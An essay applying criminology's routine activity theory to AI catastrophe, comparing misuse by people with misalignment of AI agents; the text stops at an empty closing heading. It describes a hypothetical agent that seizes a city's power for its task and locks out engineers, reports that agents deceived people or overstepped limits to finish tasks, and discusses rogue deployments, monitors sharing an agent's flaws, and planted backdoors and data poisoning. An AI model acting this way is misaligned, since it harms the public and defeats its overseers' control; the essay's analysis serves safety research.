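# Modeling AI catastrophe as motivated actors, suitable targets and absent guardians

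## What crime-opportunity theory says, and what misuse and misalignment mean

Routine activity theory holds that a predatory crime such as burglary or robbery happens when a likely offender and a suitable target meet at the same time and place, with no capable guardian there to prevent it. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out the theory in 1979 in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, and criminologists have since used it to study burglary, stalking, internet fraud and attacks on computer networks. It is one of several opportunity theories, which explain crime by the setting of an offense as well as by the person who commits it.

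Some researchers now use terms from criminology to describe harmful behavior by AI systems. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing and containing AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, sorts failed safeguards into roles that criminologists first assigned to parents, neighbors and doormen. People disagree about whether this helps to explain or prevent an AI catastrophe, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some knowledge of criminology.

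### Why crime rose in good times

Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen so much between 1947 and 1974. Incomes grew and more people went to college during those years, which should have reduced crime if hardship turns people into criminals.

They answered that prosperity had changed people's daily routines. By "routine activities" they meant the recurring things people do to meet their needs, such as going to work or school, and these increasingly took people away from home. During the 1960s, the rate of paid employment among married women rose by about 31 percent, and the share of the population made up of female college students rose by 118 percent. More houses stood empty during the day, and people spent more time among strangers. There was also more to steal, because transistors and plastics had made household goods light and durable. Cars gave thieves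 both something to steal and a way to get around. Burglary could therefore increase between 1950 and 1970 without burglars becoming any greedier.

The rest of the theory depends on the idea that crime can rise while the number of would-be criminals stays the same. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a short guide for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) still thought this the best explanation of why American and western European burglary rates rose so much in the 1960s and 1970s, though Felson was judging his own theory. They added that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year. This is probably weaker evidence than it sounds, because television sets got steadily lighter over the same years in which burglary rose, and any other steady trend of the period would track burglary fairly well too.

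### Likely offenders and motivated actors

Cohen and Felson took it as given that some people are inclined to crime and studied what allowed them to act on that inclination. In the 1979 version, the first element was a "motivated offender". Felson later wrote "likely offender", which suits the theory better because "motivated" raises a question about psychology that the theory doesn't address. The theory requires only that someone nearby might commit a crime if given the chance.

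Felson and Clarke cite experiments suggesting that many people might offend if given the opportunity. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about the cheating and steal coins from puzzles. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. Other researchers scattered stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that people were less likely to post the ones with money inside. These acts are much less serious than armed robbery, and the experiments don't show how many people would commit a serious crime if it were easy.

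Felson and Clarke go further and call opportunity a "root cause" of crime. They argue that nobody can commit a crime without the physical means and opportunity, whereas many people from broken homes never offend and many from comfortable homes do. They are right that opportunity is necessary and that no particular background is, but this does not make opportunity the more important cause, because crime also requires a willing offender, which the theory itself lists as one of its three elements. Their practical argument is better. Criminologists have disagreed for decades about what makes people criminal and have made little progress, while the features that make a shop easy to steal from are fairly plain and a manager can change them.

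For AI the usual term is "motivated actor", which *Deviant Machines* also uses. It covers any person or AI system whose aims or behavior drive a harmful act. This term includes the word "motivated", which Felson had dropped. Calling an AI system motivated in this sense implies nothing about whether it has feelings, desires or any inner experience.

### What makes a target suitable

Opportunity theorists write "target" rather than "victim" because the victim is often somewhere else. When a burglar takes a television, the television is the target, and its owner's absence helps make the theft easy. Felson and Clarke describe a target's suitability by four attributes, as the offender sees them: value, inertia, visibility and access (VIVA).

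An item's value to a thief can therefore differ from its price. Thieves take a hit CD from a record store faster than a Beethoven recording that costs about as much, because most of them would like to own the hit. Value can also change with the market. Felson and Clarke argued that thieves steal new products most in the middle of their commercial life, when many people want one and many still cannot afford it. Laptops were at that stage when Felson and Clarke wrote, and pocket calculators had passed it long before.

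Inertia originally meant weight. Thieves prefer small electronics to heavy appliances, unless the heavy item has wheels or a motor. Visibility is how exposed a target is to potential thieves, as when someone flashes cash in public or leaves valuables beside a window. Access covers street layouts, goods near a door and anything else that makes a target easy to reach. The videocassette recorder, a favorite of burglars in the 1990s, was a suitable target by all these measures.

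*Deviant Machines* applies the same test to a leaked credential (a password or access key). It has value, visibility and access, but no inertia, because a thief can copy it instantly and leave the original in place.

A lock or a safe makes a target less suitable, which criminologists call "target hardening". This differs from guardianship because a guardian has to notice what is happening, while a lock makes the target harder to take whether or not anybody is paying attention. The two are easy to confuse, and some studies of burglary have counted locks and alarms as guardians.

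### Handlers, guardians and place managers

In Cohen and Felson's early theory, the guardian was usually a neighbor, a co-worker or a retired person at home. Such people discourage crime largely by being there, and they may not know they are doing it. The guardian was seldom a police officer, because police are rarely present when a crime begins.

This role was very broad, and later work divided it. Elffers (2023), in *On Preventive Guardianship*, describes how the original guardian, in effect anyone who discourages crime, became three figures: a guardian in a narrower sense, who looks after a particular target; a handler, who keeps an eye on the offender; and a place manager, who looks after the location. Criminologists usually draw these roles as a triangle, with the offender, the target and the place as its sides and the matching "controller" outside each one. Felson, in *Those Who Discourage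 Crime*, describes crime from the offender's point of view. An offender has to get away from his handlers and then find a target with no guardian, in a place where no manager will interfere.

Handlers came first, in work Felson published in 1986. He borrowed from control theory, which explains good behavior by people's bonds to one another, and split the process into two steps. First, parents and others form an attachment with a child, which gives them a "handle" on him. Then somebody has to be able to grasp the handle by recognizing the child or finding out his name. In a village, almost any adult can do this. But a teenager with a car can drive to a part of the city where nobody knows him, so nobody there can grasp the handle even though the attachment is as strong as ever.

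The idea of the place manager comes from a 1994 study of drug markets by the criminologist John Eck. Janitors, bus drivers, receptionists and landlords can all fill the role. Felson notes that crime in a building tends to become more likely when the landlord moves out and hires nobody to look after it.

*Deviant Machines* adapts each role to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. In this version, the setting may be a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software), a registry from which programmers download code, a shared workspace or a public host.

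| Element | Controller | Everyday example | Counterpart in *Deviant Machines* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | Handler | A father who makes sure his son gets home on time | Monitoring, system instructions and operational controls on the agent |
| Target | Guardian | A clerk in charge of a jewelry cabinet | Security mechanisms that detect and interrupt unauthorized activity |
| Place | Place manager | A doorman or parking attendant | Isolation, access restrictions and control over outside connections |

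People in these roles differ in how responsible they feel, and Felson distinguishes four levels. A student watching her own bookbag has personal responsibility for it. A clerk whose job is to watch a jewelry cabinet has assigned responsibility. An accountant from the back office has only diffuse responsibility when, on her way to lunch, she sees someone hovering near the cabinet and asks "May I help you?" A passing customer has general responsibility, which is hardly any. Felson expects people to act less often and less directly as their responsibility weakens. A bystander who acts at all will probably go to find a member of staff, and the thief may leave in the meantime.

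Felson admits that it is controversial to call bystanders weak guardians. The architect Oscar Newman and the writer Jane Jacobs put great faith in ordinary people watching over a street. The criminologist Pat Mayhew found that when too many people are nearby, each expects the others to act and nobody does. Felson sides with Mayhew, though in that chapter he assumes the ranking without testing it.

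### Being there and being capable

If a guardian can work just by being present, it is not obvious what "capable" adds, and criminologists have used the term in several incompatible ways. *The capable guardian in routine activities theory* (Hollis, Felson and Welsh, 2013) reviewed over three decades of this research and proposed a refined definition. *Deviant Machines* credits Hollis and colleagues with the distinction between a guardian who is present and one who is capable, and uses it to describe an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's security systems were present but not capable, because they detected the signal and did not escalate it.

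A capable guardian has to be willing to watch, able to tell that something is wrong, and willing to step in. Any of these can fail on its own. A neighbor may be home all day with the curtains drawn. She may look out, see a man carrying a television to a van, and take him for a repairman. Or she may realize that he is stealing it and decide it is none of her business.

Yet burglars often avoid a street where such a neighbor lives, so her mere presence can prevent crime. A burglar who sees signs that somebody is home moves on because he does not know what she would do. A security camera works in a similar way, since it suggests that someone is watching even when nobody is. Presence protects a target only if the offender notices it and takes it seriously. If he goes ahead anyway, the target's safety depends on whether the guardian can detect and interrupt the attack.

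### Changing the situation

Situational crime prevention puts opportunity theory into practice. Ronald Clarke, Felson's co-author, was its main developer, and a textbook chapter, *Situational measures and mechanisms*, sets out his definition. The measures target a very specific kind of crime by changing the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, so that the crime seems harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders.

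The chapter's example is a clothes store that loses armfuls of expensive garments. The store could try to catch the gang responsible. Under a situational approach, it would hang the garments with their hooks facing alternate ways, so that nobody can lift off a dozen at once, and move the rack closer to the cash desk. Thieves could still steal, but they would need more time and get away with less.

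Felson and Clarke listed four ways to change the situation in 1998. Later versions added provocation, which makes five:

- **Raise the effort.** A steering lock means that a car thief needs more time, and probably tools.
- **Raise the risk.** A tag on a coat sets off an alarm at the shop door.
- **Cut the reward.** A driver takes the radio out of the car and carries it indoors.
- **Cut provocation.** A football stadium seats rival supporters in separate stands.
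- **Remove excuses.** A customs form asks travelers to declare what they are carrying, so nobody can plead ignorance of the rule.

The list rests on a modest theory of choice. Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish assume that offenders act for some purpose, not necessarily money, and pay some attention to effort, risk and reward, even if they don't calculate carefully. A small change in the situation will therefore deter people for whom the crime was barely worth it, but not the determined ones. These decisions depend on the offender's own estimates, and in 1997 Clarke reworded his headings to refer to "perceived" effort and risk and "anticipated" reward. For example, an alarm won't deter burglars who don't know about it, though it may help catch one.

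Cornish also pointed out that a crime is usually a sequence of steps, which he called a "crime script". In his example, a joyrider collects his tools, enters a car park, hangs about without attracting attention, picks a car, approaches it, breaks in, starts it, backs out of the bay and leaves to drive it fast for fun. He can fail at any step. Security staff may notice him loitering, the driver may come back, the car may have an immobilizer, or the gates may have closed for the night. Only one of these obstacles has to stop him, and it doesn't have to be the one closest to the theft.

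Measures of this kind are guardian-side interventions, which act on targets, settings, or the people and systems that watch over them, but not on the actor's motives. Helping young men find jobs so that they have less reason to steal is also crime prevention, but it acts on the offender's motives.

### Displacement and diffusion

Blocking a crime may only displace it, meaning that the offender moves to another place, time, target or method. Clarke, looking back on his early work, explains that displacement mattered because it bore on whether opportunity causes crime. If it does, removing opportunities should reduce total crime, whereas if opportunity only determines when and where crimes happen, removing it will just move them.

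He and his colleagues used steering locks as an early test. Manufacturers in England had to fit them to all new cars from January 1971, so the researchers compared car thefts in London in 1969 and 1973. *Situational measures and mechanisms* reports that thefts of new cars fell from 192 to 47, but thefts of older cars, which had no such lock, rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed, from 917 to 918.

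The researchers concluded that some theft may have been displaced from newer cars to older ones, though the figures, taken at face value, suggest that nearly all of it was. Two years of data from one city cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how many cars thieves would have taken in 1973 without the locks. If car theft was already rising, the locks could have prevented some thefts even though the total stayed flat. Felson and Clarke said in 1998 that evaluations usually found little displacement and that none had found it to be complete, but this claim needs checking against the evaluations themselves.

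The best-known case on the other side concerns suicide rather than crime. As suppliers removed the poison from British household gas, suicides by gas in Birmingham fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, which accounts for almost all of the fall in the city's suicide rate over those years. Other methods were still available, but many people evidently did not turn to them, even though their motive was so serious.

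A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it directly covers, an effect called diffusion of benefits. For example, thefts may fall in one car park after cameras are installed in the car park next door. Felson and Clarke put this down to offenders overestimating how far a measure reaches. A thief who has heard about the cameras but doesn't know exactly where they are may avoid the whole area.

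### Misuse, misalignment and catastrophe

The intent behind a burglary is human, but with AI the push toward harm can come from a person or from the system itself. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, while misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend.

Some harm involves neither misuse nor misalignment. If an AI system misreads a gauge and shuts down a pump, its mistake can be explained without supposing that it was pursuing a goal. Other cases involve both. For example, a criminal might tell an AI agent to steal a company's files, and the agent might also break into two other companies to get them, without being told to.

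"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Here it means harm too large for a society to readily absorb or reverse, such as thousands of deaths or the lasting loss of systems that millions of people depend on. Most crimes, including most of the serious ones, fall far short of that.

Suppose an engineer at a power company accidentally leaves a working password for the grid's control system in a public code repository. An extortionist finds it, gives it to an AI agent, and orders the agent to cut off a city's electricity in midwinter until the company pays. The agent obeys, the company cannot regain control for weeks, and thousands of people die. This would be a catastrophe through misuse.

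Now suppose nobody wishes the company or the city any harm. A research firm has told an AI agent to finish a long computation by the end of the month, and a power shortage threatens to interrupt it. The agent finds the same password, logs in, and diverts electricity from the city to keep the computation running. It also locks out the engineers who try to reverse the change. The same people die, this time through misalignment, because neither the agent's developer nor the firm intended the agent to do this.

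The target and its guardians (the power company's security staff and the systems they run) are the same in both cases, and the repository's operator is a place manager in both. In the extortion case, the motivated actor is a man, and his handlers are people with influence over him, perhaps a brother or a probation officer. In the other case, the motivated actor is the agent, and its handlers are the developer that trained it and the firm that deployed it.

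## Arguments for and against applying the theory to AI

The extortionist and the misaligned agent attack the same power company, so the same parties fill many of the roles in the crime triangle in both cases.

| Role | Extortionist using an AI agent | Misaligned agent | Does the entry differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated actor | The extortionist | The agent | Yes |
| Tool | The agent and the leaked password | The leaked password | Yes |
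| Target | The grid's control system | The grid's control system | No |
| Setting | The public repository, the power company's network, and the service or computer on which he runs the agent | The public repository, the power company's network, and the research firm's computers | In part |
| Handler | A brother or a probation officer | The developer that trained the agent and the firm that deployed it | Yes |
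| Guardian | The power company's security staff and the systems they run | The power company's security staff and the systems they run | No |
| Place manager | The repository's operator, the power company's network administrators, and whoever hosts the agent | The repository's operator, the power company's network administrators, and the research firm's IT department | In part |

The setting and the place manager are the same for the extortionist and the misaligned agent, except for where the agent runs. A power company that required a physical security key as well as a password would obstruct either attacker. The extortionist's brother could talk him out of his plan, but that would do nothing about a misaligned agent.

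The AI developer's role is harder to classify. The developer is the misaligned agent's handler because it trained the agent and can retrain it, but it has no such influence over the extortionist. If he rents the agent through the developer's service, the developer is a place manager, since it can see what he asks for and close his account. It can also train the agent to refuse him, much as a shop can refuse to sell spray paint to teenagers. If he has downloaded the model and runs it on his own computer, the developer can do nothing more, though the agent may keep refusing him for a while.

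The overlap arises partly because both attackers in the example want to control the same grid. Real threats may not share a target. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats sabotage by AI systems separately from people using AI to obtain chemical or biological weapons. A model committing sabotage would tamper with the systems or decisions of the organization it works in, for instance by altering the results of AI safety research. Somebody building a weapon needs materials and expertise. Few guardians watch over both a research codebase and a supplier of pathogens, so safeguards for one will often do nothing to protect the other.

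### The roles an AI system can fill

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) recounts a classification by Hayward and Maas that separates crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. A fraudster who uses AI as a tool to deceive people commits a crime with AI. Someone who corrupts a model's training data commits a crime against AI. In crimes by AI, the AI is the actor, and Campedelli's examples include an AI agent that bought illegal goods online in the mid-2010s.

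Crimes with AI are probably the most common so far. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse of AI by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and people with political aims. Hayward and Maas have no category for AI as a guardian, but developers already use it as one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that estimate how likely an output is to be harmful, so that the developer can stop a user trying to access dangerous capabilities.

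Campedelli wants criminologists to stop treating AI systems only as tools. He draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that gives people and things equal importance in analyzing society and so doesn't reserve agency for humans. He also distinguishes between behavior that is deviant (it departs from technical or social expectations), unlawful (it breaks a codified rule) and criminal (it falls under criminal law). When the misaligned agent diverts electricity, its behavior is certainly deviant, though a court might not call it a crime by the agent. Whether it counts as a crime hardly matters for prevention, because a security key works the same way in both cases.

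### The case for setting motive aside

Dispositional theories of crime explain why certain people are inclined to offend, while situational theories explain why offenses happen where and when they do. Yar (2005), in an article reprinted in Wall's *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), puts routine activity theory firmly among the situational theories because it takes the offender's inclination as given.

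This is attractive for AI because an AI system's dispositions are hard to establish. Even defining misalignment is difficult without making some claim about a machine's mind. Shah and colleagues define it as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, but they add in a footnote that they mean "knowing" very broadly. It includes an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, or a case where training has taught the model to believe that some harmful act is good.

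Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment differently, as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it objectionable. Full understanding might require tools for reading a model's internal workings that do not exist yet. By this definition, a model can be misaligned without anyone being able to observe it.

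The power company doesn't need to settle any of this. If its staff see a login at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address, with a valid password, they cannot tell whether it comes from a person, an obedient AI agent or a disobedient one, and they would be wise to end the session before finding out. Utilities, cloud providers and laboratories that make DNA to order are all in a similar position. Most of them cannot change how an AI model behaves, but they can control access to what they own.

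The argument works well for measures that physically stop an act and less well for deterrents, which depend on the modest theory of choice that Clarke and Cornish assumed. A defender can revoke a password without any theory of machine minds, but needs at least a rough one to predict what a warning will do. Similarly, a visible monitor will deter an AI agent only if the agent notices it and gives it some weight, which depends on the agent's dispositions. Campedelli treats it as an open question whether machines will simply mimic humans and whether theories of crime developed for humans will be enough.

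### Means, motive and opportunity

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, divides the problem in a similar way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in those months, and groups the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards.

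METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates on its own without the company's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its assessment may be too generous, because the companies could redact material and could withdraw silently before approving it, and METR admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

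METR investigates motive, which Cohen and Felson took as given. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR also treats ability separately, whereas Cohen and Felson included it in their description of the offender, which was reasonable for crimes like stealing a television from an empty house. The separation matters for AI because METR's main reassurance was about what the agents were unable to do. METR's scheme is coarser than the triangle on the defender's side, since its "opportunity" category combines the target, the guardian and the place manager.

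Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) uses almost the same division for people who harm an organization from within. According to NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a deliberate act by an insider requires capability (the ability to carry it out), opportunity (access and a reasonable expectation of success), and motivation (a reason to act). NPSA advises organizations to address all three. Employers can do so because they hire and manage the people involved. NPSA also warns that a clumsy response can push a troubled employee further toward harm.

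The crime triangle suits an outsider who has to find a way in, but an AI agent that works inside a company already has access, as a human insider does. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend treating an AI system as an "untrusted insider".

NPSA also points out that its factors are interdependent, because someone with a very strong motive may acquire new capabilities or create an opportunity. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set motive aside, because a measure that stops casual offenders may fail against determined ones. To judge how safe a target is, defenders need some idea of how hard the attacker will try, as well as knowledge of the target's guardians.

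On a much larger scale, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crime through policing, the world has limited ability to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, nuclear weapons are easy to make from ordinary materials. Most people would never build one, but the small fraction who would could devastate civilization.

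Like Cohen and Felson, Bostrom assumes that somebody will be willing to do harm. But the target in his hypothesis is civilization as a whole, which nobody can move to a safer place, and the change is in how much damage a few people can do. The remedies he considers are correspondingly drastic and include restrictions on technology, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. The crime triangle suggests smaller, more local measures, and his hypothesis gives some reason to doubt that they would be enough. A shop can tolerate a few thefts a year, but if a single success would be catastrophic, a measure that stops nine attempts in ten may only postpone the catastrophe, unless attempts are rare.

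### Why developers separate misuse from misalignment

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and they organize their defenses around this distinction, which the triangle ignores. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI system is. They separate the two because the measures that handle bad human actors "vary significantly" from those that handle bad AI systems.

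Under one proposal, AI developers try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. They protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict risky capabilities to vetted users, and monitor for attempts to bypass these safeguards. To address misalignment, they try to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does.

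Monitoring and access control appear on both lists, so the measures overlap more than the split suggests, but developers use them somewhat differently. A developer worried about misuse looks for suspicious users, while one worried about misalignment looks for a model that misbehaves even when the user is innocent. A model that refuses to help an extortionist is acting as a guardian, but it can do this reliably only if it is not misaligned itself, so a developer would be wrong to count its refusals as protection against both threats.

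Among its measures against misuse, DeepMind suggests using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly, so that even people with access to dangerous capabilities could not do severe harm. This measure doesn't depend on whether the intent comes from a person or an AI, since a patched control system would be just as hard for a misaligned agent to break into. DeepMind's split between misuse and misalignment makes sense for a company deciding how to train and release a model, but it is much less useful to a power company.

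### Motives that a developer can change

Felson and Clarke set motive aside because criminologists had made so little headway in changing it. AI developers, unlike police dealing with burglars, can shape a model's behavior before releasing it, test it repeatedly in simulated situations, and retrain it if they dislike the results. A developer who took the theory too literally would neglect efforts to change a model's motives, which may be the best measure available.

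The value of training as a safeguard depends partly on whether developers can tell when it has worked. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Much of the August assessment rests on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to misbehave without detection). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Training may still be a developer's most effective measure, but nobody can yet confirm that it has succeeded, and other people's safety shouldn't depend on it alone.

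A developer can work on motives and guardians together. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that the likelihood of sabotage by highly autonomous models would depend on both the extent to which they had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during testing. The setting was partly at fault, since the models could reach the internet only because the test environment was misconfigured. The models' behavior also contributed, because internet access alone would not have led to the intrusions.

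The triangle can partly accommodate this by treating the developer as a handler. But Felson's handlers influence people through a bond, as when a father can restrain his son because the son cares what he thinks. A developer can change a model's dispositions directly, and calling both of them handlers obscures that difference.

### An actor that can disable its guardians

In the crime triangle, the offender and the guardian are different people. There are exceptions in ordinary crime, such as a night watchman who robs the warehouse he guards, and NPSA's guidance exists to address such insiders. With AI, the two roles could routinely overlap. Anthropic reported in February that it was using Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards. Shah and colleagues expect that people will struggle to supervise systems more capable than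 themselves, so they plan to use AI for some of the oversight.

If the monitor is a copy of the agent it watches, any flaw in one is probably in the other. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. The monitor may fail to flag behavior it would have produced itself, even if it isn't conspiring with the agent.

An agent could also weaken guardians that don't exist yet. Anthropic's February report lists eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. In one, a model hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, and in another it poisons the data developers will use to train those models.

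How much this counts against the framework depends on the actor's capabilities. METR's findings imply that in early 2026, a company actively looking for a large rogue deployment could still have found it and shut it down. As that advantage shrinks, the number of guardians becomes less useful to a defender, and it matters more whether there is at least one the actor can't compromise. Cohen and Felson had little reason to consider this, because burglars usually can't control the neighbors who might stop them.

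### Do offenders and targets meet on a network?

Routine activity theory requires offenders and targets to meet in time and space, and Yar doubted that they do so online in the required sense. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020) describe his two objections in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*. The first is that online spaces are volatile and have no distances between them, so an offender is never near a target or far from it. The second is that time online is disorderly, so it is hard to say when the two will meet. Yar still concluded that the theory's core concepts carry over to a significant degree, but that the differences make a "simple, wholesale application" problematic.

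His critics reply that offenders and targets still converge, but through a network of devices that can bring them together even if they are never online at the same moment. For example, a phishing email may sit in an inbox for hours after the sender has gone offline, until the victim opens it. Miró-Llinares and Moneva also use the idea of "cyber places", such as forums, where people can act without being physically present. Like streets, these places vary in how open and busy they are. The repository that holds the grid password is one such place. The engineer leaves the password there on one day, and the extortionist or the agent finds it on another.

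Yar later helped test the theory. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, examined what predicted victimization in six cybercrimes. Visibility clearly played a role, while the results for guardianship were weak or mixed. These findings only partly answer Yar's earlier objection, because visibility could predict victimization whether or not offenders and targets converge as Cohen and Felson described.

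*Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments*, an interview study of data theft from organizations, distinguishes a thief's choice of target from his choices during the attack. This distinction may help explain the mixed results, since a safeguard could have a large effect on how far a thief gets without affecting whom he attacks.

The theory is weaker when applied to online crime. Cohen and Felson attributed the rise in burglary to a change in how often offenders came across unguarded houses. If every connected computer is within reach at all hours, the frequency of such encounters explains much less, and the theory becomes more of a checklist than an explanation of crime rates. Networks also let one person reach thousands of targets at once, and an AI agent running in many copies could reach far more.

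Some distance remains, though, because whether an agent can reach the grid depends on its permissions, network connections and passwords. An agent in a sandbox without internet access is, in practice, far from the power company. One wrong setting can remove that distance, as happened in the tests of the Claude models.

### Harm without an offender

The theory assumes an offender, but a catastrophe can happen without one. Shah and colleagues describe two further areas of risk, mistakes and structural risks, that don't require an adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The triangle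 still has some use without an offender, since a limit on how much current the agent can send down a line protects it from errors as well as attacks.

Structural risks are harder to fit into the theory. These are harms that arise among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls. Suppose every power company in a region hands its operations to AI agents because its rivals are doing so, and lays off the engineers who could run the grid by hand. Years later, a fault that those engineers would have fixed in an afternoon leaves the region without power for weeks, even though no company meant any harm and no agent disobeyed.

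The companies' removal of safeguards can be described as an absence of guardians, but the interesting question is why they removed them. Cohen and Felson asked a similar question about empty houses, which they explained by work and prosperity rather than by burglars. Their theory still needed a burglar to complete the crime, and this case has no equivalent offender. One of Bostrom's types of vulnerability covers such cases, in which many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their paper because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot easily supply. A framework built around offenders also has to leave them out, so it would be a mistake to use it as a complete account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

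Some harm is a side effect of pursuing an unrelated aim. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's August report for concentrating on AI systems that do intentional harm. He thinks most of the harm in recent failures at OpenAI was incidental. The triangle applies well to incidental harm, because a motivated actor doesn't need to want the harm. For example, the agent that took the city's electricity was only trying to finish a computation.

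### When people make a model misaligned on purpose

A person can also misuse AI by making a model misaligned. Anthropic's August report distinguishes misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that somebody engineered. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, misalignment counts as engineered if any mind, human or AI, caused it on purpose. This includes data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves.

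A more patient extortionist could plant documents on public websites for a developer to collect as training data. A future agent trained on them could learn to cut off the power when it encounters a certain phrase. The extortionist may be in prison by the time this happens. The engineer using the agent that day has done nothing wrong, so the developer would find nothing suspicious by monitoring its users. Although the intent is human, the developer would have to look for the planted behavior with the methods it uses to detect misalignment.

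This case is hard to classify by asking which actor has bad intent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas of risk overlap, and give the reverse example, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights. They advise developers to include measures from each area, and leave open whether combinations need additional measures.

Under the crime triangle, the extortionist's plan consists of two events with different actors and targets. When he plants the documents, he is the actor, the training data is the target, and whoever screens the data is the guardian. When the agent cuts off the power, the agent is the actor and the grid is the target. Cornish's idea of a crime script applies to the whole sequence. The plan fails if the developer filters out the documents, if testers discover the phrase, or if the control system rejects the command.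 The power company can set its control system to reject such commands without knowing about the documents or the phrase.

Anthropic judged the risk from engineered misalignment to be low. It argued that inserting a capable backdoor without detection would be difficult, and that people acting in their own interest would be unlikely to try. The first claim concerns guardians, and researchers can test it by trying to insert backdoors themselves. The second claim concerns motive, which Cohen and Felson preferred not to rely on. It is also doubtful in this case, because someone who could black out a city could extort money by threatening to do so.

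## What probability models show when intent can come from people or AI

The power company in the earlier examples has to protect its grid without knowing whether the next intruder will be an extortionist or a misaligned agent. Some simple algebra shows when this ignorance matters. Suppose that

total risk = (human attempts × chance each succeeds) + (AI attempts × chance each succeeds)

Here, "attempts" means the expected number of attempted attacks in a year, so total risk is the expected number of successful attacks in that year. When a person orders an AI agent to attempt an attack, that counts as a human attempt because the person supplied the intent.

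Now suppose the company adds a safeguard that doesn't change the number of attempts. It multiplies the human chance of success by h and the AI chance by a. If people accounted for a share p of the original risk, then

fraction of risk remaining = (p × h) + ((1 − p) × a)

When h and a are equal, p drops out, and the company can work out how much the safeguard helps without knowing whether a person or an AI is more likely to attack. Otherwise, the answer depends on p. A safeguard is therefore neutral to the source of intent if it cuts a person's and an AI's chances of success by the same factor.

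Which safeguard is better can depend on how much of the risk comes from people rather than AI systems. A hypothetical safeguard that halves the risk from both leaves 50 percent of the total, whatever the mix. A second cuts the risk from people by 80 percent but doesn't reduce the risk from AI. If people cause 70 percent of the risk, the second safeguard leaves 44 percent (14 from people and 30 from AI), which is slightly better than the first. If people cause only 30 percent, it leaves 76 percent, which is much worse. The second safeguard is better when people cause more than 62.5 percent of the risk, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that share.

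Exact neutrality is probably rare, but the company doesn't need it, because the remaining fraction of risk always lies between h and a. A safeguard that leaves 40 percent of one kind of risk and 60 percent of the other will leave between 40 and 60 percent overall. A purchase is dangerous when h and a are far apart, because a wrong guess about the attackers could then leave much more risk than expected.

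A visible guard may reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. The algebra still holds if h and a include this effect, but the company then has to predict how each kind of attacker will react, as with any deterrent.

### Factors that misuse and misalignment share

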